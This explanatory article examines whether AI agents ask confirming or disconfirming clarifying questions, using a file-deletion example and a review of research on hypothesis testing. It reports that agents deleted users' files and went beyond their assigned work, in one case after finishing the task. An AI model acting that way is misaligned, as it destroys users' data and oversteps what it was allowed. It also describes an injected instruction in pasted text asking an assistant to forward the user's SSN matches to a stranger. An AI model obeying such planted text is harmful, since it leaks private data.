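# Do language models ask users confirming or disconfirming questions about what they want?

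## What makes a question confirming or disconfirming

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks because a request can be read in more than one way. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "clear out the old drafts in the project folder". (An AI agent is a program, built on a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can open, move and delete files by itself.) The user might want the agent to delete the drafts, move them to an archive folder, delete only those that a later version has replaced, or list them for review before doing anything. People use "clear out" in all four ways, and the request doesn't make clear which one the user means.

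The leading interpretation is the reading of a request that the asker currently thinks most likely. Suppose an agent's leading interpretation is that the user wants it to delete every old draft. The agent can ask a question that gets a "yes" if this is right, or one that would reveal the mistake if it is wrong. Psychologists have studied that choice in people since 1960, when Peter Wason published an experiment in which people had to guess a rule about numbers. Researchers now run versions of the same experiment on language models, but they know much less about what the models ask users.

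### Four questions about one folder

The table gives four questions the agent could ask, and the answer a careful user would probably return under each reading of the request.

| Question | Delete all | Archive all | Delete only replaced versions | List for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming: "Should I delete all the old drafts?" | Yes | No | No | No, not yet |
| Disconfirming: "Is there any old draft you want to keep?" | No | Yes | Yes | Maybe, let me look |
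| Contrastive: "Should I delete the old drafts or move them to an archive?" | Delete | Archive | Delete | Neither yet |
| Open: "What should happen to the old drafts?" | "Delete them" | "Put them in the archive" | "Get rid of the ones we've replaced" | "Show me what's there" |

A confirming question gets a "yes" if the agent's leading interpretation is right. The one in the table is about as good as a confirming question can be, because a "yes" fits only one of the four interpretations. A "no" is less useful because it rules out only the leading interpretation and leaves the other three.

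A disconfirming question is one the user should answer "no" if the leading interpretation is right, so a "yes" counts against that interpretation. Its row in the table is nearly the confirming row with the answers swapped. Both questions separate "delete all" from every other interpretation, so it hardly matters which one the agent asks if the user reads carefully and answers truthfully.

The wording matters because some users tend to say "yes" whatever the true answer, which is called acquiescence. A hurried user who says "yes" to the confirming question loses the drafts. If the same user says "yes" to the disconfirming question, the agent may wrongly conclude that something should stay, but the only consequence is that it asks one more question. McKenzie's handbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* lists acquiescence among the ways askers become overconfident. They ask questions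 to which "yes" supports their hypothesis, and they don't allow for respondents' tendency to say "yes". The disconfirming wording may also help by prompting the user to think of exceptions. Someone who had forgotten about a half-finished chapter might remember it when the agent asks what to keep.

A contrastive question names two or more plausible interpretations and asks which one the user means. The user cannot easily approve it without thinking, because a bare "yes" does not answer it. However, the options may not cover what the user wants, as the fourth column of the table shows. When asked whether to delete or archive, a user who wants to lose only the replaced versions will probably say "delete", since that is the closer option. The agent will then delete the half-finished chapter as well, because the question did not settle how many files the user had in mind. The agent could instead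 list all four interpretations, but a list of twelve would be tiresome.

An open question does not suggest an interpretation of the request, so it leaves the most room for an answer the agent has not thought of, such as that a colleague should get a copy of the drafts first. It also takes the most effort to answer, and the user may feel that the original request was clear enough and reply "just clear them out".

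### Testing a reading on single files

The agent can also test its interpretation on particular files. Suppose the folder holds six files: `report_draft_1`, `report_draft_2`, `report_final`, `costs_draft`, `budget_v1` and `budget_v2`. The agent takes "old drafts" to mean the files with "draft" in their names. The user actually means any file that a later version has replaced, and is still working on `costs_draft`.

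Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, distinguish two sets of cases. The hypothesised set contains the cases that fit the asker's hypothesis, here the two report drafts and `costs_draft`. The target set contains the cases that fit the true rule, which in a conversation is what the user really wants. Here, those are the two report drafts and `budget_v1`. The sets overlap in the two report drafts, but neither set contains all of the other.

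A positive test checks a case that should be in the target set if the current hypothesis is right, as when the agent asks whether to delete `report_draft_1`. A negative test checks a case that should be outside the set under that hypothesis, as when the agent asks whether to delete `budget_v1` too.

A falsification is an answer that shows the current hypothesis to be wrong, and both positive and negative tests can produce one. If the agent asks whether to delete `costs_draft`, a positive test, the user will say no. If it asks about `budget_v1`, a negative test, the user will say yes. Either answer falsifies the agent's hypothesis. A "yes" about `report_draft_1` is much less informative, because the user would say yes whether or not the agent had understood the request. Klayman and Ha call such a result an ambiguous verification. Verifications can't prove the hypothesis unless the agent asks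 about every case, which is feasible in a folder of six files (it amounts to the list for review) but impractical in a folder of four thousand. A single falsification is enough to disprove the hypothesis, at least in a laboratory where the experimenter's answers contain no errors. Users misremember what is in their files, so a surprising answer from one of them is strong evidence but not quite proof.

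People easily confuse running a negative test with trying to prove themselves wrong. Klayman and Ha point out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean either examining cases that the hypothesis places outside the target set or examining the cases most likely to show that the hypothesis is wrong. An agent that asks about `costs_draft` because it has doubts about it is seeking disconfirmation in the second sense, but it is running a positive test. Klayman and Ha also show that which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesized set and the target set overlap.

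An agent that writes its own questions can ask about the same case in a confirming or a disconfirming way. If its hypothesis puts `costs_draft` among the files to delete, "Should I delete `costs_draft`?" and "Do you want to keep `costs_draft`?" are both positive tests in Klayman and Ha's sense, since both check that file. But the hypothesis implies a "yes" to the first question, which makes it confirming, and a "no" to the second, which makes it disconfirming. McKenzie describes positive testing by the answer instead of the case: the tester prefers questions that should get a "yes" if the working hypothesis is true. In Wason's number task, the two descriptions pick out the same tests because the experimenter always answers one fixed question, whether the numbers fit the rule. In a conversation, they can pick out different tests because the wording can vary. It is safest to use "positive"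 and "negative" for the case under test, and "confirming" and "disconfirming" for the answer that the wording leads one to expect.

### What "confirmation" can mean

Confirmation bias is an umbrella term for tendencies to seek evidence for a belief one holds, or to interpret evidence in its favour. Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) uses it for the "inappropriate bolstering of hypotheses or beliefs whose truth is in question". Klayman and Ha had already complained that investigators used the term to mean different things. At least three of those meanings describe something that could happen in the project folder.

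The agent might ask only about cases that it expects to fit. It would ask about `report_draft_1`, then `report_draft_2`, then other files with "draft" in the name, and never about `budget_v1`. In Nickerson's example of the same problem, a person who suspects that the category is "small red circle" and looks only at small red circles will not find out that small blue circles also belong to it. This can happen without any wish to be right. Some studies nevertheless call a mere preference for positive tests "confirmation bias", which is one reason to check what a study measured before accepting its label.

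Choosing tests that are unlikely to prove one wrong is a different habit. Suppose the agent asks, "You'd like me to sort out those drafts, right?" The question counts as confirming because the leading interpretation predicts a "yes", but all four readings predict the same answer, so psychologists would call it undiagnostic. In Nickerson's account, an observation is diagnostic to the extent that it is consistent with one hypothesis and less consistent with its competitors. "Should I delete all the old drafts?" is equally confirming in form but far more diagnostic, so the form of a question does not by itself determine how much the asker can learn.

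An agent can also interpret the user's answer in favour of what it already believes. Suppose it asks the contrastive question and the user replies, "Whatever's easiest, though I might need the cost figures." An agent that takes this as permission to delete everything asked a reasonable question but misused the answer. Such cases are harder to judge than they look because, as McKenzie notes, it can be sensible to doubt evidence against a favoured belief. For example, a person who hears that the Earth is cone-shaped should probably doubt the informant.

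Whether language models ask confirming or disconfirming questions depends on how they choose cases and tests. How they interpret the replies is a separate matter, and either can go wrong without the other. McKenzie argues for keeping the two apart because a one-sided choice of tests wastes questions but need not make the asker overconfident. An agent that has asked only about files with "draft" in the name can still keep track of having learned nothing about the rest. The harm comes when it also treats the answers as if the tests had been fair.

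A question also doesn't show why the asker chose it. Nickerson recounts an objection the psychologist Wetherick made in 1962 to Wason's interpretation of the number task. Wetherick argued that the same test could come from a person hoping to confirm one idea or from a person trying to eliminate another. Likewise, "Should I delete `costs_draft`?" could be a request for a go-ahead or a deliberate check on the most doubtful file. Motives are even harder to establish in a language model than in a person, so it helps that questions can be classified by their possible answers, as in the table, without knowing the motive.

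### When the asker goes on to act

A person who ends Wason's game with the wrong rule only announces that rule, but an agent that misreads a request can delete files. OpenAI and Anthropic both give hypothetical examples of this. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, a user asks an agent to "organize my files", and it deletes what it takes for duplicates and moves the rest into new folders.

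Real deletions have other causes as well. In July 2026 developers complained that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had destroyed their files. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said that in most of the cases OpenAI had investigated, the model tried to create a temporary home directory by redefining the setting that holds the path of the user's home directory, then deleted the user's home directory by mistake. Asking the user which files to remove would not have caught that. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports three developers' accounts of the model going beyond the work they had assigned, in one case after it had finished the task. These incidents show how much an agent with access to files can destroy, but they are not evidence about misread requests.

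Asking the user helps with a narrower class of problem. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) separates the gaps an agent can fill by research during a task from "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle". In the project folder, the agent can find out for itself that `budget_v2` replaced `budget_v1`, but it can't find out whether the user cares about `costs_draft` without asking.

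A model can also ask too many questions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling side effects in the real world. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial clarifying questions and, when the user's goals are unclear, to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It also warns that repeated requests for approval of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Anthropic has found that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and its coding agent now has a mode that presents the whole plan once for the user to edit and approve. Habituation is a particular problem for confirming questions, because a user who automatically says "yes" also approves the model's misreadings.

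Several of the replies that OpenAI presents as good examples still ask confirming questions. Before booking a business trip to London, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a limit of $4,000, and asks whether they sound right. The list gives the user something specific to object to, which "Shall I book it?" alone would not. Another user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, then asks, "Sound good, or do you want me to handle anything differently?" This combines a confirming question with an open one, but most of the protection comes from archiving, because a user who says "yes" without reading can still get the emails back. Similarly, an agent that moved the old drafts to an archive folder would be wrong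 under three of the four readings, but it could undo the mistake in each case.

In OpenAI's contrastive example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a stray instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The assistant asks whether the user really wants this or whether malicious text got mixed in. The question states the alternative, so the user does not have to think of it on their own.

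Anthropic describes the difficulty as balancing pausing too often against not pausing often enough, and reports that its model Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A count of check-ins does not record what the agent asked. An agent could stop at the right moment, ask "Shall I go ahead and clear out the old drafts?", get a "yes" from a user who meant any of the four things, and delete `costs_draft`.

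## 1960 to 1980: Wason's number task and the case for falsification

Much of the evidence that people test their own ideas badly goes back to one short experiment. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the triple 2-4-6 and told them that it fitted a simple rule. They had to find the rule by writing down triples of their own, with a reason for choosing each one. After each triple, the experimenter said whether it fitted the rule. The students kept a written record of all this, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

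Each student announced a rule when highly confident that it was right. If it was wrong, the experimenter said so and the student went on testing. The session ended when the student announced the right rule, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Wason chose it because 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as "numbers increasing by two", and every triple that fits such a rule also fits the true one. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" can propose 8-10-12, 20-22-24, 100-102-104 and so on forever, and get a "yes" every time. Only a triple that increases, but not by two each time, such as 2-4-7, can show the student that this belief is wrong.

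Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often "increasing intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. Ten students got it right at the second announcement and five more after that, so 21 found the rule in the end. The common summary that about a fifth of people solve the task counts only first announcements, which is the relevant count for an agent about to delete files.

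The 22 students whose first announced rule was wrong had tested an average of 3.68 triples before announcing it, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right. For 18 of the 22, the reason they had written beside their first triple reappeared in the rule they announced. Most of them therefore had an idea before they asked anything, and the answers did little to change it. Wason had asked the students to find the rule with as few triples as possible, which may have hurried some of them.

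### Two students and a ratio

In one of the six student records Wason printed, a 19-year-old first-year student began with 8-10-12, explaining that each number was two more than the last. She said she chose 14-16-18 and 20-22-24 as even numbers in order of size, then 1-3-5 because it again added two. All four got a "yes", and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time.

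After hearing that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, which was also wrong. She tried 3-10-17 and 0-3-6 and announced that the gaps had to be equal, which is nearly the same rule. Her next triple, 12-8-4, got her first "no", but she kept the idea of equal gaps and announced that one must always add the same number. She then tried 1-4-9, which got a "yes", and after 17 minutes she announced the right rule. All nine of her earlier triples had equal gaps, so she could not have learned from them that unequal gaps were allowed.

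A 25-year-old third-year student found the rule at her first announcement, in nine minutes. These were her tests:

| Triple | Her reason | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 12-24-36 | Last digits are even and go up in twos | Yes |
| 8-10-12 | Even numbers going up in twos | Yes |
| 2-6-10 | Even numbers going up in fours | Yes |
| 6-4-2 | Even numbers going down in twos | No |
| 2-6-8 | Even numbers, ascending | Yes |
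| 8-54-98 | Even numbers, ascending | Yes |
| 1-17-23 | Ascending numbers | Yes |
| 1-18-23 | Ascending numbers | Yes |
| 1-2-3 | Ascending numbers | Yes |

Her first triple showed that the gaps need not be two, her fifth that they need not be equal, and her seventh that the numbers need not be even. Each of these triples got a "yes" despite breaking a rule that had fit all the earlier answers. But as Wason pointed out, the "no" to 6-4-2 could not eliminate "increasing by two", because that rule also excludes descending triples.

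To measure the difference between students like these, Wason checked each reason a student had written against the triple beside it and every later triple. He then divided the number of incompatible pairings by the number of compatible ones and called the result an eliminative/enumerative index. A high value meant that the student was ruling ideas out rather than collecting cases that fit. The index averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong.

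The ratios can be recalculated from the published records. The first student's four opening triples give ten pairings, two of them incompatible because 1-3-5 breaks the "even numbers" reason she had written twice. Her ratio is therefore 0.25, almost exactly her group's average. The second student's nine triples give 45 pairings and a ratio of between 2.2 and 2.5, depending on how one reads her first reason. Part of the gap comes from her longer record, since a person who changes her mind will collect more incompatible pairings the longer she continues. The average of 1.79 also comes from only six people.

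Later researchers use a simpler version, the I:C ratio, which is the number of tests incompatible with the tester's current hypothesis divided by the number compatible with it. The two measures can give very different results. Both students would have scored zero on the simpler one, because every triple in their records fits the reason written beside it. Wason's 1.79 is therefore a poor benchmark for a study that uses the I:C ratio.

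### Wason's reading and Wetherick's objection

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. He contrasted this with the philosopher Karl Popper's advice that scientists should try to falsify their hypotheses instead of gathering support for them. Wason thought that the students could easily have followed this advice, even without another rule in mind. They could have taken a triple like those that had already got a "yes", changed it to break their current rule, and seen what the experimenter replied.

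Wason also considered a more charitable explanation, that students who knew number-series puzzles from school might have assumed only one rule could fit 2-4-6. That could explain a first wrong announcement, and 10 of the 13 students who made exactly one wrong announcement got the rule right at their next. It explains much less well why nine students announced two or more wrong rules. More than half of the triples that students proposed right after a wrong announcement still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, and Wason compared this to a magician blaming a failed spell on the pronunciation.

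Alternatively, these students may have preferred to ask the experimenter whether their rule was right. Wason thought this unlikely because they could so easily eliminate a rule themselves, but he may have dismissed it too quickly. Students faced no penalty for a wrong announcement, and they learned from it whether a whole rule was right, whereas testing a triple settled only one case. An announcement is in effect a confirming question ("Is the rule to add two each time?") put to someone who knows the answer and always tells the truth. Wason objected that real life has no such authority. That is true for a scientist studying nature, but an assistant can ask the user about an unclear request, and the user, though fallible, is usually the best authority available.

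The first student's 1-3-5 illustrates Wetherick's 1962 objection that a person's motive cannot be inferred from the test they choose. The triple fitted "add two", the rule she went on to announce, so she could have been looking for confirmation. But it also broke "even numbers in order of size", her reason for the previous two triples, so she could equally have been eliminating a competing rule. Wason's index captures some of this because it compares new triples with earlier reasons. A count of the triples that fit the tester's favourite rule would miss it.

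Klayman and Ha trace the dispute between Wason and Wetherick partly to confusion between running negative tests and looking for falsifications. Wason made the true rule broader than the rules people think of, so only negative tests could falsify their guesses. A student who wanted to be proved wrong but tested only triples that increase by two would have found no counterexample. The results therefore show that the students ran the wrong tests for this task, but not that they wanted to be right.

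Wetherick also argued that the example 2-4-6 leads people to an overly narrow hypothesis, according to *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gale and Ball, 2005). Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens supported this in 2002, when they found that participants formed fewer narrow hypotheses if led to believe that the pattern in the example had arisen by chance. People normally assume that an example is meant to be informative, and 2-4-6 suggests a more specific rule than rising numbers. The wording of a request can mislead in the same way. A user who says "old drafts" draws attention to files with "draft" in the name, whether or not the name matters.

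In 2001, Rossi and colleagues changed the rule to "decreasing numbers" and presented 2-4-6 as a triple that broke it. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that participants still began with hypotheses about increasing numbers and tested triples that fitted them, such as 3-5-7, but now the answer was "no". They received more than four times as many "no" answers as a group doing the ordinary task and tested almost twice as many triples before announcing a rule. More than half found the rule at the first attempt. Testing triples that fit the hypothesis fails in Wason's version, but it worked well here because no triple could fit both the hypothesis and the true rule.

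### Telling people to falsify

In 1977 and 1978, the psychologists Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney studied falsification using simulated research environments, laboratory tasks made to resemble scientific work. Klayman and Ha count both studies among those in which people looked mainly at cases they expected to have the property in question, so this preference is not limited to number triples. Early attempts to instruct people out of it on the 2-4-6 task had little success, although telling people to try to prove themselves wrong should help if they fail because they don't try.

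Two studies in 1984 did find a benefit from teaching people to disconfirm. In *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving*, Gorman, Gorman and colleagues (1984) had groups look for a rule that separated correct from incorrect playing cards. They told some groups to play cards they thought would be wrong and to check whether the wrong cards followed a pattern. These groups made significantly more attempts to falsify their hypotheses. The researchers then trained individuals to disconfirm, to confirm or to use no particular strategy on the 2-4-6 task. Those who learned to disconfirm were significantly more successful.

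Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, also compared instructions to disconfirm, instructions to confirm and no special instructions. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, quote the example used to explain each strategy. Someone whose hypothesis is "three equal numbers" can try to disconfirm it by proposing 5-7-9, where a "yes" would show that it is wrong, or try to confirm it by proposing 8-8-8, where a "yes" would give it some support. People who followed the disconfirming advice got significantly more falsifying answers and did better on the task.

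Gorman and Gorman thought their study succeeded where earlier ones had failed because they did not tell participants whether a guess was right until the whole experiment was over. This fits the suspicion that Wason's students were announcing guesses to test them. Participants can rely on the experimenter to falsify their guesses, whatever their instructions, unless that feedback is withheld and testing triples is the only way to find a mistake.

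Telling people to disconfirm their hypotheses does not always help. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version*, Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987) changed the rule from "increasing numbers" to "three different numbers". Participants told to disconfirm did propose more triples that broke their own hypotheses, but they could not get the disconfirming information they needed and did no significantly better than the others. The broader rule helps to explain why. Only a triple that repeats a number gets a "no", and a person who is trying to disconfirm a hypothesis by varying the order and the gaps may never think to write 4-4-7.

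### Two rules instead of one

Tweney and colleagues found a more effective change in 1980. They kept Wason's rule and the example 2-4-6 but told participants to discover two rules, DAX and MED. Increasing triples were DAX and all others were MED. The experimenter answered each proposed triple with "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted the rule, so each answer gave the same information as in the original task. About 20 per cent of participants state the rule correctly at their first announcement in the ordinary version, while later studies of the two-rule version commonly report over 60 per cent.

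According to Klayman and Ha, these participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, although one would expect them to have run more. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and looked for examples of each. Suppose a participant believes that DAX means "increasing by two" and MED means "increasing by unequal steps". She proposes 2-4-7 as an example of MED, and the experimenter says "DAX". She meant it only as a positive test of MED, but it has the same effect as a negative test of DAX and shows that her DAX rule is too narrow.

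Psychologists have disagreed about why this works. One idea was that people make poor use of feedback that they are wrong, and that a neutral label such as "MED" avoids this problem. Gale and Ball tested this in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (2006) by giving some participants two rules labelled "DAX" and "MED" and others two rules labelled "fits" and "does not fit". Both groups did better than people with a single rule to find, so the benefit comes from looking for a second rule rather than from the labels.

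Wharton, Cheng and Wickens proposed in 1993 that the two rules help because they are complementary. On their account, every triple that is not DAX is MED, so a mistake about one rule exposes a mistake about the other, as in the 2-4-7 example. Gale and Ball's 2006 results favoured this explanation over the one based on labels. However, in an earlier experiment, Gale and Ball used rules that were not exact complements, and people still did much better than with one rule, so complementarity can't be the whole explanation. People with two rules also tend to propose more triples, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the advantage remains when researchers hold the number of triples constant.

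Gale and Ball analysed the triples people proposed in the 2006 experiment and found that the two-rule instructions led more people to try at least one descending triple. People who tried one were also more likely to succeed. Gale and Ball suggested that a descending triple provides a useful "contrast class", the set of alternatives that a person naturally compares something with. For example, comparing 2-4-6 with 6-4-2 makes it most obvious that the numbers in 2-4-6 go up.

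Their 2005 conference paper followed this up with 43 first-year psychology students. Each student had to find two rules, called DAX and MED, and had to propose exactly ten triples before making one guess at the end. Everyone saw 2-4-6 as an example of DAX. Of the 23 students given 6-4-2 as an example of MED, 17 (74 per cent) found the DAX rule. Of the 20 given 4-4-4 instead, only four (20 per cent) found it. Some students in the 4-4-4 group said that DAX meant "three different numbers", as a comparison of 2-4-6 with 4-4-4 would suggest. Although both groups were looking for two rules, the 4-4-4 group did no better than people usually do when looking for one.

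Nobody in either group found the rule without proposing a descending triple, but 12 of the 33 students who proposed one still failed. Being close to the rule may also partly explain why students proposed one, since a student who already suspects that order matters has a good reason to try numbers in reverse. The choice of example is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. But the example 6-4-2 is also a substantial hint, because a student who sees it labelled MED knows before testing anything that DAX excludes one descending triple.

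Given Wason's diagnosis, it is odd that a descending triple is so useful. A "no" to 6-4-2 falsifies neither "increasing by two" nor "even numbers in increasing order". It seems to make people notice a property of 2-4-6 that they had taken for granted, and they can then consider a rule that mentions only that property. Gale and Ball connect this with a model by Oaksford and Chater (1994), in which people vary one property of their hypothesis at a time, test a triple with the altered property, and keep only what the successful triples have in common. The third-year student's record looks very much like this process.

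### Thinking in opposites

In 2023, Branchini and colleagues tested whether people could learn to produce such contrasts themselves. They gave 120 adults Wason's ordinary task and let them announce up to three guesses at the rule. Half of them first received a short lesson about a row of three shapes. They learned to list what the shapes had in common, take one property at a time, and test a row with the opposite property. For example, if all the shapes had straight sides, they would try three with curved sides, and a "yes" would mean that straight sides didn't matter. The researchers used shapes to avoid mentioning any property of numbers.

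Of the trained participants, 78 per cent found the rule and 95 per cent tried a descending triple, compared with 37 and 60 per cent of the untrained participants. Most of the advantage came early, with 27 of the 60 trained participants right at their first announcement but only three of the 60 untrained ones. The untrained figure is well below the usual fifth, so the training looks somewhat better than it would against a typical group. The trained participants who solved the task also took longer, since they had to write out properties and their opposites.

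The training might have worked simply by making people examine 2-4-6 more carefully. To test this, Branchini and colleagues (2025) compared three groups of 60: one learned to use opposites, one learned to list properties and test triples that had them, and one had no training. Listing properties hardly helped. In that group 38 per cent found the rule, compared with 36.66 per cent of the untrained group and 78.33 per cent of the opposites group. The last two figures are identical to those from 2023, and Branchini and colleagues do not say whether the two studies share participants, so it would be unwise to count them as independent.

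The comparison also doesn't show which part of the lesson helped. The opposites group learned that a "yes" to an opposite case makes a property irrelevant, which is Wason's method of elimination in everyday language. The property group received no such explanation and learned to test triples that shared the property, which would nearly always get a "yes" in this task. The advantage could come from thinking of opposites, from understanding what a surprising "yes" rules out, or from both. Researchers have since tried similar aids on language models, where they can more easily vary one sentence of the instructions at a time.

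## From 1978: confirming questions put to a person

In Wason's number task, the experimenter truthfully answered "yes" or "no" and volunteered nothing else. Someone answering questions about themselves, however, may agree just to be agreeable, correct a wrong assumption, or mention something the asker had not thought of. In the late 1970s, social psychologists began to study how people test ideas about each other, using personality interviews instead of number triples.

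Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, gave each of 58 women at the University of Minnesota a card describing either a typical extravert or a typical introvert. Each woman planned an interview to find out whether a stranger fitted the description, choosing 12 questions from a list of 26. Student judges had already classified 11 of the questions as ones people would typically ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", and 10 as ones they would ask a known introvert, such as "What factors make it hard for you to really open up to people?" The other five, including one about career goals, were neutral.

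Women testing for extraversion chose more extravert questions than women testing for introversion, who chose more introvert questions. Whether they believed a personality test had already classified the stranger made no clear difference. Snyder and Swann offered 30 other women a $25 prize for the most revealing set of questions, but that made no clear difference either. Only two of the 30 chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

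In another experiment, 30 women tested whether a member of a sorority (a women's student society) was an extravert. Half learned that 23 of its 30 members were extraverts, and half that only seven were. Snyder and Swann compared both groups with women from their earlier experiments and concluded that these odds had not affected the choice of questions. Burchell (1986), in *Confirmation Bias and the Testing of Hypotheses about Other People*, compared the two groups directly and found a small effect. The table shows the average number of questions of each kind that each group chose, with the numbers expected from choosing 12 at random.

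| | Extravert questions | Introvert questions | Neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that 23 of 30 were extraverts | 6.93 | 3.00 | 2.07 |
| Told that 7 of 30 were extraverts | 6.07 | 3.87 | 2.07 |
| Random choice | 5.08 | 4.62 | 2.31 |

These women chose one or two more questions about extraversion than they would have by chance, but at least a quarter of their questions were about introversion, so they were not looking only for confirmation.

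Snyder and Swann also had 40 pairs of strangers hold the interviews over microphones and headphones. Twelve judges listened to some of the answers without hearing the questions. They rated people as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic when the interviewer had been testing for extraversion than when the interviewer had been testing for introversion. The other six ratings differed in the same direction, but not reliably. Since Snyder and Swann had assigned the hypotheses at random, they concluded that the questions had drawn out behaviour that fitted the hypotheses.

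However, someone who has to explain how to liven up a party will sound like a person who livens up parties, especially to a listener who, like the judges, does not know the question. The interviewers knew the questions and could have allowed for their effect on the answers. Snyder and Swann did not ask the interviewers what they had concluded, although they cite Swann's doctoral research as evidence that people do come away believing their hypotheses. Burchell ran similar interviews and found little sign of this, even when interviewers had asked one-sided questions.

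### Questions that take the answer for granted

The question about livening up a party is loaded, because it takes the hypothesis for granted and asks for details. It begins "What would you do if", so nobody can answer "no", as a user could to the confirming question in the project folder example, "Should I delete all the old drafts?" An agent would be asking a loaded question if it asked, "Which of the old drafts should I delete first?"

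Swann and Giuliano (1987) write in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction* that the rules of conversation oblige people to go along with the premise of a loaded question. They report that the people interviewed in 1978 nearly always did so, even when their answers misrepresented what they were usually like. Loaded questions may also mislead anyone listening. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) proposed in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers treat the question as evidence about the person being asked, because they assume the asker had a reason for it.

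Burchell suspected that people would rarely ask such questions if nobody gave them a list. Forty people each wrote nine questions to test for extraversion or introversion. Two judges then sorted these together with the 26 from 1978, without knowing which were which. The judges classed half of the 1978 questions as loaded, but only 2.8 per cent of the ones people had written. In a further experiment, Burchell asked people to choose eight questions from a new list on which one in three was loaded. Of the questions they chose, 32 per cent were loaded, about the same share as on the list, as if they had not noticed the difference.

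People do seem to notice what such a question assumes when they have to say it aloud. One of Burchell's interviewers began to ask in what situations the other person wished to be more outgoing, paused, and asked instead whether they sometimes wished it. The interviewer returned to the original question only after hearing "yes". Burchell says this kind of rewording was not at all unusual. Much of what looked alarming in the 1978 study therefore came from its list, which supplied questions that few people would have thought of and that some would have corrected halfway through.

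Swann and Giuliano agree that people seldom write loaded questions, but they found that a milder preference for confirming ones remained. They asked 49 students to write five questions to test whether someone was dominant or submissive, and five more to test whether someone was extraverted or introverted. Swann and Giuliano then picked out the confirming and disconfirming questions, using two judges' ratings of which trait a "yes" would indicate. The rest were open, offered a choice between the two traits or had nothing to do with either. These are the average numbers per student:

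| Trait the student was testing for | Confirming questions | Disconfirming questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Submissiveness | 1.04 | 2.40 |
| Extraversion | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| Introversion | 0.83 | 2.25 |

Swann and Giuliano emphasise that students asked about a trait more often when they were testing for it than when they were testing for its opposite. That is true in all four cases, though only the difference for extraversion was clearly reliable on its own. But the table shows that students testing for submissiveness or introversion wrote more than twice as many disconfirming questions as confirming ones. Students preferred to ask about dominance and extraversion whatever their hypothesis.

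They may have thought that such questions reveal more, since an extravert can have a quiet evening but an introvert may find it hard to act like an extravert. They may also have found them more polite. Burchell's judges said they would feel least comfortable asking a stranger the loaded questions about introversion, such as what makes it hard to open up. Averaged over both ends of each trait, about 60 per cent of the questions that pointed either way were confirming. This preference is real but weak, and a study that tested only for extraversion would have greatly exaggerated it. Its weakness matters when reading later summaries such as that of Sacchi et al. (2014), who write that interviewers generally ask about features consistent with what they already believe.

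Confidence strengthens the preference for confirming questions. Swann and Giuliano told 68 other students that a personality test had classified someone as an extravert or an introvert, and had them choose eight questions from a list of 20. Students told that the test was extremely accurate chose an average of 4.72 confirming questions and 3.29 disconfirming ones. Those told that it was wrong almost as often as right chose 3.91 and 4.09, so they had no preference. The confident students also chose more loaded confirming questions (2.69 against 1.79). Burchell found a similar increase for loaded questions about extraversion but none for introversion. This does little harm when the asker is right, but a confident asker who is wrong is more likely to use the questions that make it hardest for the other person to say so.

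### Telling two hypotheses apart

Other psychologists objected that Snyder and Swann had measured the wrong thing. Trope and Bassok argued in 1982 that a good question is one that the two kinds of person would answer differently, and that someone who chooses a question for that reason may happen to choose a confirming one. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) recounts that Trope and Bassok told participants how common each feature was under both hypotheses, and that participants chose questions by how well they separated the two hypotheses. *Search and Evaluation Strategies in Belief Revision* (Rusconi, 2010) notes that Trope and Bassok found no preference for a "yes" in their first experiment and only a weak one in their second.

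Skov and Sherman (1986) removed personality from the problem. They asked participants to imagine a planet with two kinds of invisible creature, Gloms and Fizos, and to find out which kind they had met. Participants saw a list of 12 features, with the percentage of Gloms and of Fizos that had each one, and chose two to ask about. For example, 90 per cent of Gloms and 50 per cent of Fizos gurgle a lot, while 28 per cent of Gloms and 32 per cent of Fizos eat iron ore. A question about gurgling is much more useful because nearly the same share of each kind eats iron ore.

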